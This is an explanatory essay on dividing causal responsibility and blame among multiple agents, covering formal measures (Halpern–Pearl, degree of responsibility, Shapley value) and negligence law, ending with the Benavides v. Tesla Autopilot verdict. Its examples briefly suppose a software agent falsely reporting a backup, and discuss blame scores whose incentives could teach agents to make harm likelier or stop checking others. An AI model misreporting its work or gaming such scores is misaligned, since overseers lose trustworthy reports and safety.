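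The measure can assign almost no blame to each member of a group that caused a harm together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, and everyone does. Because no fisherman could have made much difference alone, each has a blameworthiness close to zero, even though together they destroyed the stock. The paper's solution is to assign blame to the group and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a method of sharing out a total.

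In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers addresses the problem by changing what an agent must believe to be responsible. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers counts an AI system as in control of any action that results from its program running correctly. The agent meets the belief condition if it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

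The second possibility applies to a firing squad of ten, in which each member is sure that the victim will die whatever they do. On Beckers's account, each member is responsible because each could have declined to be a cause of the death. If responsibility depended only on the probability of death, nobody would be responsible.

Reducing the chance of the outcome takes priority over reducing the chance of causing it, because an agent trained only to avoid causing harm could learn to make harm more likely when doing so made the agent less likely to be a cause. Beckers imagines a bomb wired to two switches, each controlled by a different assassin. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on a switch that sets off the bomb. By turning on the other switch, the second assassin makes the explosion certain but, because of the wiring, lowers the probability that their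 choice will be a cause from 60% to 40%.

### Results that depend on the model

Small changes to a model can change which actions count as causes, even when the facts stay the same. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that has the same structure as the simultaneous shots. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. In the simplest model, each is part of a cause. If the modeller adds variables that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a full cause. If the modeller adds only the variable for "match alone", the lightning is a cause and the arsonist's match is not part of one.

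Halpern regards this as a strength, because the variables in a model reflect what the modeller cares about. That defence is reasonable, but less reassuring when a company can choose the model used to score its own product. An evaluator could limit the problem by fixing the variables and available actions before the test and using the same ones for every system.

There is some evidence that modellers can avoid adjusting a causal model endlessly. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that a modeller who keeps adding variables has good reason to accept a model once its answer about causation stops changing. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) found that, under certain assumptions about what is normal, adding a variable can change the answer from "yes" to "no", but no later addition can change it back.

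Experts also disagree about how to define a cause. Suppose A loads a gun for B, who doesn't shoot. C shoots the prisoner, but would have held fire if B had shot. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, A's loading of the unused gun is part of a cause of the death. Beckers considers this a mistake and builds on an older idea, in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of events that together guarantee the outcome. Under his definition, simultaneous shots each count as a full cause, and loading the unused gun does not count at all. The choice of definition would matter if one software agent gave another permission to delete files, the second never used it, and a third deleted them.

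Long interactions make such disagreements more common. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue that existing definitions neglect the conditions under which agents choose their actions, such as what other agents have already done. They tested this on a version of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions per game. In most games, the Halpern–Pearl definition picked out at least two actions that broke the researchers' proposed requirement, and the but-for test picked out at least three. After correcting for such problems, the researchers found that the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method of assigning responsibility. These figures measure disagreement with the researchers' own requirements, so they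 do not show that the older definitions were wrong that often.

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when outcomes depend partly on chance, several causal models can reproduce the same probabilities but imply different things about what would have happened in a particular run if one action had been different. More data on how often crashes occur would not decide between them. A simulator helps because its code specifies how each event follows from the last, and the evaluator can change one action and rerun the scenario. The result still depends on whether the simulated drivers react as real ones would.

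### Careful and careless causes

A careful action can be just as much a but-for cause as a careless one, as with the car that is hit while waiting at a red light. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) find the same problem in computer security in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*. In their example, a user checks a server's identity with three notaries, as the rules require, but the notaries lie and an attacker obtains the user's password. The attack could not have succeeded without the user's actions, so they are part of the cause, although the user did nothing wrong.

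An agent can also be careless without causing harm. Datta and colleagues cite the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had failed to replace a part. A rule that charges people only for harms they cause would rightly not charge the pilot for the dive, but it would also miss a serious danger to future passengers.

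One reply is to build norms into the definition of cause. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) discuss a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while the next-door neighbour fails to water them. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been different or the neighbour had watered them, but some philosophers count only the weather as a cause. The equations do not capture this difference, so Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, where "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what a rule requires. To show that an action was a cause, the evaluator may use only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. The most normal of these alternatives also determines how strong a cause the action was.

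This resolves the case of the car at the red light. The evaluator ignores the alternative in which the car drives through the light, because that is less normal than what happened, so stopping is not a cause. The alternative in which the following driver brakes is more normal than what happened, so that driver's failure to brake is a cause. In the wide-gap cut-in, both the cut-in and the agent's failure to brake remain causes, because changing lanes safely and braking in time are both normal. In the narrow-gap version, whether the agent's failure to brake is a cause depends on whether the evaluator considers instant braking normal for an automated car or compares the agent with human drivers.

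Experiments that Halpern and Hitchcock cite suggest that people reason somewhat like this. Participants were more likely to say that an action caused a bad outcome if they thought the action was morally wrong or if it broke a policy. This is evidence about how people use the word "cause", but it does not show that a safety score should follow that usage. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that people may disagree about what is normal. They maintain that once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, the equations describe objective facts, while judgments about which event was the cause depend partly on norms that people can defend or criticize.

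The ranking largely fills the role of a standard of care in negligence law. An evaluator who decides whether a 1.5-second delay is normal is already deciding how well the agent should drive. Adding a separate test for carelessness would count that judgment twice in the score.

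## Dividing one harm among several agents

A definition of cause determines whether an action was a cause, but not how much responsibility it carries. In the wide-gap cut-in, both the cut-in and the agent's failure to brake caused the crash, so an evaluator who wants a score still has to decide how much responsibility to assign to each car. Some formal methods measure how close each action came to deciding the outcome. Others start with a total and divide it among the agents.

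### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by counting changes. An action that was not a cause of the harm has a degree of responsibility of 0. For an action that was a cause,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to be different before changing this action would prevent the harm.

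Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501.

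Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets the evaluator suppose that other people acted differently. Every voter in the 11–0 election is therefore a cause. Under the later version, any six of the votes together form a cause, and dividing 1 by the size of that group gives the same 1/6.

In the wide-gap cut-in, either car alone could have prevented the crash, so each has a degree of 1. The same is true of the software agent that falsely reported a backup and the one that deleted the files without checking. If two agents send a command to wipe the same folder at the same moment, each has a degree of 1/2, because removing one command would save the folder only if the other were also removed.

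*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that although these numbers lie between 0 and 1, they do not behave like probabilities. In the 6–5 election, they add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. They also use the measure to check computer systems for weak points. A component with a degree of 1 for the system's success is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/3 means the system could lose two components and still work.

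Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ignores the size of each contribution. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would have made it collapse. Each person has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each action, which would change the degrees to 0.9 and 0.1. In their own version of the example, the porch collapses only under both loads, and the paper gives each person a degree of 1/2. But each load is then a but-for cause, so by their definition each person should have a degree of 1, with or without weights.

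The degree of responsibility can also depend on the model. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first, as in the case of the faster sniper. Suzy's degree is 1/2 if the model leaves out whose rock hit, and 1 if the model includes it. Even when the model includes it, her degree is 1/2 if the evaluator refuses to consider a situation in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses.

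### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that the evaluator knows all the facts. To measure blame, Chockler and Halpern look at the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted, and average the degree of responsibility over them:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Because nobody knows which rifle has the live bullet, all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

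Suppose the software agent under test was 99% sure that the backup existed. It therefore believed that deleting the files had a 1% chance of causing the loss, so its degree of blame is 0.01, although its degree of responsibility is 1. The evaluator can instead calculate blame from the beliefs the agent should have had, as with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure.

The evaluator can also assess blame using what people know after the harm. In another example, a farmer sprays insecticide, raising a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone falls ill, the spraying has an expected cost of $30 (10% of $300). If the neighbour then catches a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. The two figures are consistent because a 30% chance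 of paying $100 has an expected cost of $30. An evaluator who scores only the runs that ended in harm should use the larger figure, and one who scores every run should use the smaller.

### Blaming the group first

The fishermen who destroyed their stock each had almost no blameworthiness, so Friedenberg and Halpern ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating. They apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula to the whole group. The difference in probability, δ, is now how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated in a particular way, and the extra cost includes the cost of coordinating. The evaluator uses the form of coordination that gives the highest blameworthiness. The group has little blameworthiness if the fishermen have no common language, because the cost of coordinating is then very high, but it has a lot if they could easily have agreed to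 fine anyone who overfished.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blameworthiness using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time. Each agent's arrival may raise the group's blameworthiness, because the larger group could have done more to prevent the harm. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining. In a formula, agent *j* receives

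Σ [(|*G*| − 1)! (*n* − |*G*|)! / *n*!] × [blameworthiness of *G* − blameworthiness of *G* without *j*]

where *n* is the number of agents and the sum covers every group *G* that contains *j*.

They chose this method because it is the only one that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group, and renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent adds more to every group's blameworthiness in one situation than in another, it must receive at least as much blame in the first.

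In the paper's example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, but five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of her colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any *n* members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100*n*, to raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points. Changing her vote would have cost her 2,000. Given these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and her share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would be 0.120.

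If social pressure would have added only 3*n* points, the committee's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but her share rises slightly, to 0.079. The group had fewer good options, so her own vote mattered more. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still receives 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

Each of these shares depends on one member's beliefs and costs, so shares calculated for different members may not add up to the group's total. An evaluator who wants to divide a single total has to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

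### What each number hides

The two methods give different answers even in simple cases. The table is based on the assumption that everyone knew the facts and could have coordinated without effort.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two agents could have prevented the harm alone (wide-gap cut-in) | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Both agents had to act differently (two commands to wipe a folder) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
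| 6–5 vote | 1 for each winning voter | 1/6 for each winning voter |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |

In the wide-gap cut-in, either car alone could have prevented the crash, so the first to join adds everything and the second adds nothing. With the two commands, the first agent to join adds nothing and the second adds everything. Each agent joins first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases.

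The Shapley value doesn't show whether the agent under test could have prevented the harm alone, which is what an engineer looking for defects most needs to know. The degree of responsibility does show this, but not how many others could have done the same. Chockler and Halpern point out that a voter on the winning side has a degree of 1 in both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, although responsibility seems more diffuse in the larger one. The voter's Shapley value is 1 in the first vote and 1/100 in the second. Once the causal model exists, an evaluator could report both measures with little extra work.

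The Shapley value is useful because it can divide a harm that an agent could have reduced but not prevented. In the narrow-gap cut-in, braking after a human reaction delay would have lowered the speed at impact from 10 to 7.4 m/s. The agent could have removed 2.6 m/s by itself, while the other car could have removed all 10 by staying in its lane. The agent adds 2.6 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its share is the average, 1.3 m/s, or 13%. If the evaluator measures impact energy, which depends on the square of the speed, the agent's share is about 22%. The degree of responsibility for the crash itself is 0 for the agent and 1 for the other car.

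### When agents act many times

Friedenberg and Halpern's method allows each agent only one action, but a driver or software agent makes many decisions, each of which affects what other agents do later. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied teams that share a goal and act repeatedly. They measured a team's loss as the difference between its average performance and the best it could have achieved, and compared ways of dividing that loss.

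An invented case shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose one software agent sometimes falsely reports that it has made a backup, which costs the company 4 units a week on average. The agent under test could check every report, which would cost 3 units a week and prevent all the losses, so checking is worthwhile. Ideally, the other agent would report truthfully and nobody would need to check.

| Method | No checking (loss of 4): other agent / agent under test | Checking (loss of 3): other agent / agent under test |
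|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Average participation | 2 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The Shapley value divides the whole loss, but it triples the blame on the agent under test when that agent starts checking, even though the company is better off. The blame rises because the calculation also includes the case where the agent works with a perfect partner, and checking a perfect partner wastes 3 units. A training process that penalized an agent's Shapley share could therefore teach it not to guard against other agents' mistakes.

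Marginal contribution blames each agent only for the loss it could have prevented by changing its own behaviour while the others kept to theirs. This rewards checking, but the blame adds up to 5 when the loss is 4, and to 0 when the loss is 3. Average participation, which the researchers invented as a compromise, takes every possible group of agents, divides the loss that group could have prevented equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages the results. It rewards checking in this case and never assigns more than the total loss, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

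Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic proved that no method of assigning blame can guarantee all four of these properties: it divides the whole loss among the agents, treats equal contributors equally, assigns no blame to agents who make no difference, and never blames an agent more for improving the team's performance.

They demonstrated the incentive problem in a simulated grid of squares, some of them dangerous. One agent steered through the grid, and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first and performed best when that model was accurate, so its blame should have been lowest then. It was lowest under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the closely related Banzhaf index, which gives every group equal weight.

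Another experiment varied how many agents had to cooperate. Four agents moved through a graph and earned a reward at each step if at least *m* of them chose a particular action, but none ever did. Marginal contribution assigned the whole loss to each agent when *m* was 1, because any of them could have fixed the problem, but assigned no loss to anyone when *m* was 2, because no agent could have fixed it alone. Average participation assigned less of the loss as *m* rose, from all of it when *m* was 1 to one fifteenth when *m* was 4. The total under the Shapley value never changed, so an evaluator could not tell from those scores whether one agent or all four had needed to act.

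These calculations require the agents' policies (the rules by which they choose actions), which an evaluator may have to estimate from behaviour. In the experiments, treating the best estimate as correct typically blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version of the Shapley value, which gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, never blamed an agent too much but left more of the loss unassigned. The researchers concluded that no single method is best.

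### Finding the causes of one outcome

It is hard to tell from average performance why a particular run went wrong. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) studied the actual causes of single outcomes in settings where each agent sees only part of the situation. They proposed a new definition of actual cause because existing ones gave strange results when one agent's choice depended on another's.

In one of their examples, which resembles that of the drowning soldier, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water instead of the wine. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

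The but-for test can also wrongly count inaction as part of the cause of a harm. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water, and uses the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second. The victim survives only if an evaluator changes both decisions, so the test treats doing nothing at the second chance as part of the cause of death.

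The new definition starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in that set counts as part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the alternative version of events. Otherwise it is a background condition. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the cause in the two-chance example, and the bodyguard's choice is not a cause in the other example.

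The researchers also changed how they calculate responsibility from causes. Under an extension of Chockler and Halpern's method, an assassin who would have tried again if the first attempt failed has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. An agent could lower its score by being ready to make more mistakes. The revised method does not count an agent's own background actions in its favour, so both assassins have a degree of 1. It also averages over many causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree.

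The Goofspiel tests had two teams of two. In each round, the players bid cards for a prize, which went to the team with the higher combined bid. The researchers examined 50 games for each of five deck sizes to find the actions that stopped one team from winning. In one short game that ended 0–0, they found 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and background conditions. Most of the responsibility shifted from one player to another as the method considered more of this information. So even evaluators who agree on what caused an outcome can disagree about who was more responsible.

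Some errors in the older definition matter more than others. Removing causes that contained unnecessary actions or conditions changed the Chockler–Halpern degrees in only 1 of the 250 games. But those degrees were the most sensitive to the other correction, which reclassified actions that an agent had taken with different information.

### Following an effect through other agents

A different decision by one agent can prevent a harm directly or by changing what other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two routes. In its main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would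 have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

The method measures the part of this effect that works through the agents by leaving out the override but having the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made after it. This part is 0.374 of the 0.82, or 45.6%. The remaining 0.446 is what would be lost if the override had changed the later decisions but had not directly affected the patient. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, and divides the second among the patient's states at different times according to how much each one helps to predict the difference.

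In a driving test, the same method could show how much of the benefit of braking earlier depends on other drivers' reactions. In a log replay, that part is zero because the other cars never react. The results also depend on an assumption about how chance events would have turned out after a different action, which data from the runs cannot confirm.

### Weighing reward against responsibility

Mu and Najib (May 2026) use the Shapley value to divide responsibility when outcomes depend on chance. For each group of agents, they calculate how likely the harm would be if that group behaved as it did and the other agents did their best to prevent it.

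In their example of two cars at a snowy junction, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. A crash happens unless at least one of them stops. Neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If only car 1 had failed to brake, the probability would have been 0.6, and if only car 2 had failed to brake, 0.2. If both had braked, it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The shares are:

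- Car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' shares of responsibility add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the cars could not have avoided the remaining 0.12. If both cars brake and still crash, neither bears any responsibility.

Mu and Najib then suppose that each agent tries to maximize its expected reward minus λ times its responsibility, where λ sets the size of the penalty. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

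A penalty of this kind does not guarantee the safest result. Suppose that not braking saves each car time worth 3 units, that λ is 10, and that a crash affects the cars' payoffs only through the penalty. Car 1 always brakes, because its penalty for not braking would be at least 4.8 units. Car 2 never brakes, because its penalty for not braking is at most 2.4. In equilibrium, only the car with the better chance of stopping brakes, and the probability of a crash is 0.2 instead of 0.12. A larger λ would make both cars brake, so the designer has to choose λ for the particular situation.

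The method also has the incentive problem from the 2021 study, because it gives the same shares as that study's Shapley method when the loss is the probability of harm. An agent's responsibility can rise when its action makes a crash less likely, if the same action would have been a mistake alongside a perfect driver.

### Computing the shares and adding them up

All of these methods require much more computation as the number of agents grows. Chockler and Halpern show that finding the degree of responsibility is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known fast general solution. An exact Shapley value requires a calculation for every possible group of agents, and there are 4 groups for two cars and more than a million for 20 agents. For each group, the evaluator may also have to work out how its members could best have behaved. In the Goofspiel experiments, the researchers searched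 exhaustively but considered only combinations of up to four actions.

A more basic difficulty is that the evaluator needs to know how the other agents would have acted. The Goofspiel study assumed full knowledge of the players' policies and of every chance event. Mu and Najib assumed that agents choose actions using only the current state. An evaluator can meet such conditions when the other actors are programs whose code is available, but must estimate the behaviour of human drivers or another company's software.

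Whether the shares should add up to one depends partly on what the score is for. An evaluator counting harms across a fleet needs shares that preserve the total, as Koopman's equal division does. But each agent's share then depends on how many others contributed. If a third software agent had to approve the deletion of the files, and did so without looking, the Shapley value of the agent under test would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 even though its behavior hadn't changed. A company could therefore improve its agent's score by adding a careless approver. The agent's degree of responsibility would stay at 1, which makes it a better measure of the agent's own conduct.

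Some philosophers doubt that every harm can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a definite amount. On this view, a group can be to blame even when it makes no sense to divide the blame among its members.

The shares also do not reflect how badly each agent behaved. In the wide-gap cut-in, the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility for the crash to the other driver, who swerved in without looking. It would assign the same share for a careful, lawful lane change that left the same gap. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that courts may also consider how far each party departed from the legal norm, which their formula does not include.

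## How negligence law splits the blame

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Courts have divided losses between careless people for more than two centuries, based on how careless each person was. Evaluators can borrow negligence law's rules for careless victims, careless third parties and losses with several causes, along with decided cases that show how each rule applies to real facts. Companies that deploy AI agents also face claims under these rules, so a score based on them gives some warning of legal trouble.

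### Four tests for a careless act

The person suing (the plaintiff) has to prove that the person sued (the defendant) owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind whose risk made the conduct careless. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars, describes each of these four elements. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them.

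Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, so every driver owes one to everyone nearby. Duty is less obvious for software agents. An agent with permission to delete a company's files plausibly owes the company some care in using that permission. An agent that merely notices another agent about to delete the files may have no duty to step in, unless its operator gave it that job.

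A breach is conduct that a reasonably careful person would have avoided in the same circumstances. The Restatement lists three main considerations: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Courts also take sudden emergencies into account, so they don't expect a driver with one second to react to find the best manoeuvre. Breaking a safety law without an excuse generally counts as a breach in itself, so a scorer can treat running a red light as careless without further analysis. Conduct can also be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's bad conduct. For example, a driver who sees a car weaving between lanes has a reason to keep away from it.

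To test for factual cause, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had been careful. This rules out some of the alternatives that made the but-for test hard to apply. Staying in the parking lot, for example, no longer counts as an alternative, because driving is not in itself careless. Where two careless acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, the Restatement counts both as causes. So if two agents carelessly wipe the same folder at once, each is a cause of the loss, even though the other would have wiped the folder anyway.

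Courts often describe the last test as foreseeability. In the Restatement's version, defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. After the Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck. If stopping there was careless, the reason was that other drivers might swerve or fail to stop, so the SUV driver's mistake does not end liability for the stop. If a rock had fallen from a hillside onto the stopped car and injured its passenger, the stop would still be a but-for cause. But the risk of falling rocks is not what makes stopping on a freeway careless, so the injury would lie outside the scope of liability. Lawyers use the term "superseding cause" for a later event that relieves the first party of liability.

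### From all or nothing to percentages

Under the early rule, known as contributory negligence, any carelessness by the plaintiff that helped to cause the loss defeated the claim. The rule grew out of *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). Forrester had left a pole across part of the road while repairing his house, and Butterfield hit it while riding fast at dusk, although there was still enough light to see it from 100 yards away. The court gave Butterfield nothing because he had not taken ordinary care for his own safety. Four US states and the District of Columbia still apply the rule in most cases.

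*Davies v. Mann* (1842) softened the rule. Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where Mann's wagon, going too fast, ran into it and killed it. Davies won because the wagon driver could still have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. One judge observed that otherwise a driver could justify running over a man asleep in the road. Under this doctrine, known as last clear chance, the party who had the final opportunity to prevent the loss bears all of it.

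Both rules put the entire loss on one side. Comparative fault replaced them in most of the United States during the twentieth century. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), a speeding taxi hit a driver who had turned left across oncoming traffic, a crash much like the robotaxi crash that Koopman and Widen describe. The trial court rejected her claim. The California Supreme Court instead adopted pure comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's compensation by their percentage of fault, however high it is.

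Most states have adopted modified comparative negligence, which reduces a plaintiff's damages in proportion to their share of the fault but awards nothing if that share is too high. Some states deny recovery at 50% of the fault, and others only above 50%. The Restatement drops last clear chance as a separate doctrine, though a jury can still consider who had the better opportunity to avoid the harm when it sets the percentages.

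When several careless parties harm an innocent bystander, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under several liability, each party pays only its own percentage of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one party, and that party must then try to recover the others' shares. The difference matters when one party has disappeared or has no money.

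Suppose a crash causes a loss of 100, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the agent under test and 70% to another driver. The table shows what the agent's operator would have to pay under this split and the opposite one. The victim is the other driver in the first four rows and a bystander in the last two.

| Rule | Agent 30% at fault | Agent 70% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 0 | 0 |
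| Last clear chance, if the agent had it | 100 | 100 |
| Pure comparative fault | 30 | 70 |
| Modified comparative fault | 0 | 70 |
| Several liability | 30 | 70 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to 100 | Up to 100 |

If an agent has 30% of the fault for a loss of 100, its operator can therefore owe nothing, 30 or 100, depending on the state and on who was hurt. Under modified comparative fault, a small change in fault can also cause a large jump in liability. In states where an injured person with more than 50% of the fault recovers nothing, the operator pays nothing if the agent has 49% of the fault and the injured driver 51%, but pays 50 if they are equally to blame. A fault filter with a 50% threshold has the same defect. For scoring, the most useful rule is to multiply the loss by the agent's percentage of fault, as courts do under pure comparative fault and several liability.

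### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide fault between a distracted driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

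McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn him or brake. According to Tesla's manual, its automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software allowed drivers to use it on roads like this one. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

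The plaintiffs took the case to trial only on strict product liability, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting Tesla, so they had to prove that the product was defective, not that Tesla had been careless. The two questions overlap, though, because one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs proposed three missing features: software limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Florida's comparative-fault statute also covers strict liability, so the jury could divide fault between a defective product and a careless driver.

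Causation was the harder issue. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road. One of the plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. According to Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash*, the defence also called McGee's negligence a superseding cause. That argument is hard to reconcile with the theory of the case, since driver inattention is the risk that a monitoring system exists to control. In August 2025, the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

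The jury valued the losses at $129 million before any reduction. The court then applied Tesla's percentage to each award.

| Claimant | Full damages | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's father | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's 67% share came to $86.43 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so they could not recover any part of that sum that his settlement didn't cover. Under joint and several liability, they could have sought that part from Tesla.

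If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. His 67% share exceeds the limit in every state with ordinary modified comparative fault, and any fault defeats a claim under contributory negligence. He would have recovered 33% of his loss only in the minority of states with pure comparative fault. Florida was one of them at the time of the crash, but it switched to a modified rule in 2023.

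### Two hundred million dollars outside the percentages

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla. The court did not multiply this amount by 33%, because punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, not to repay a loss as compensatory damages do. According to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The judge told jurors to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how bad its conduct was, and its financial resources when they chose the amount.

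The percentage of fault may still affect the size of the punitive award. A Florida statute generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla bases the cap on the $42.57 million it has to pay, which gives $127.71 million. If the cap should be based on the full $129 million, it is $387 million, and the award is well within it. Tesla gives the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap were based on the full loss. One answer is that a small share of the fault doesn't always mean mild misconduct, since the other party may have behaved even worse.

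In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that those states' attorneys general filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

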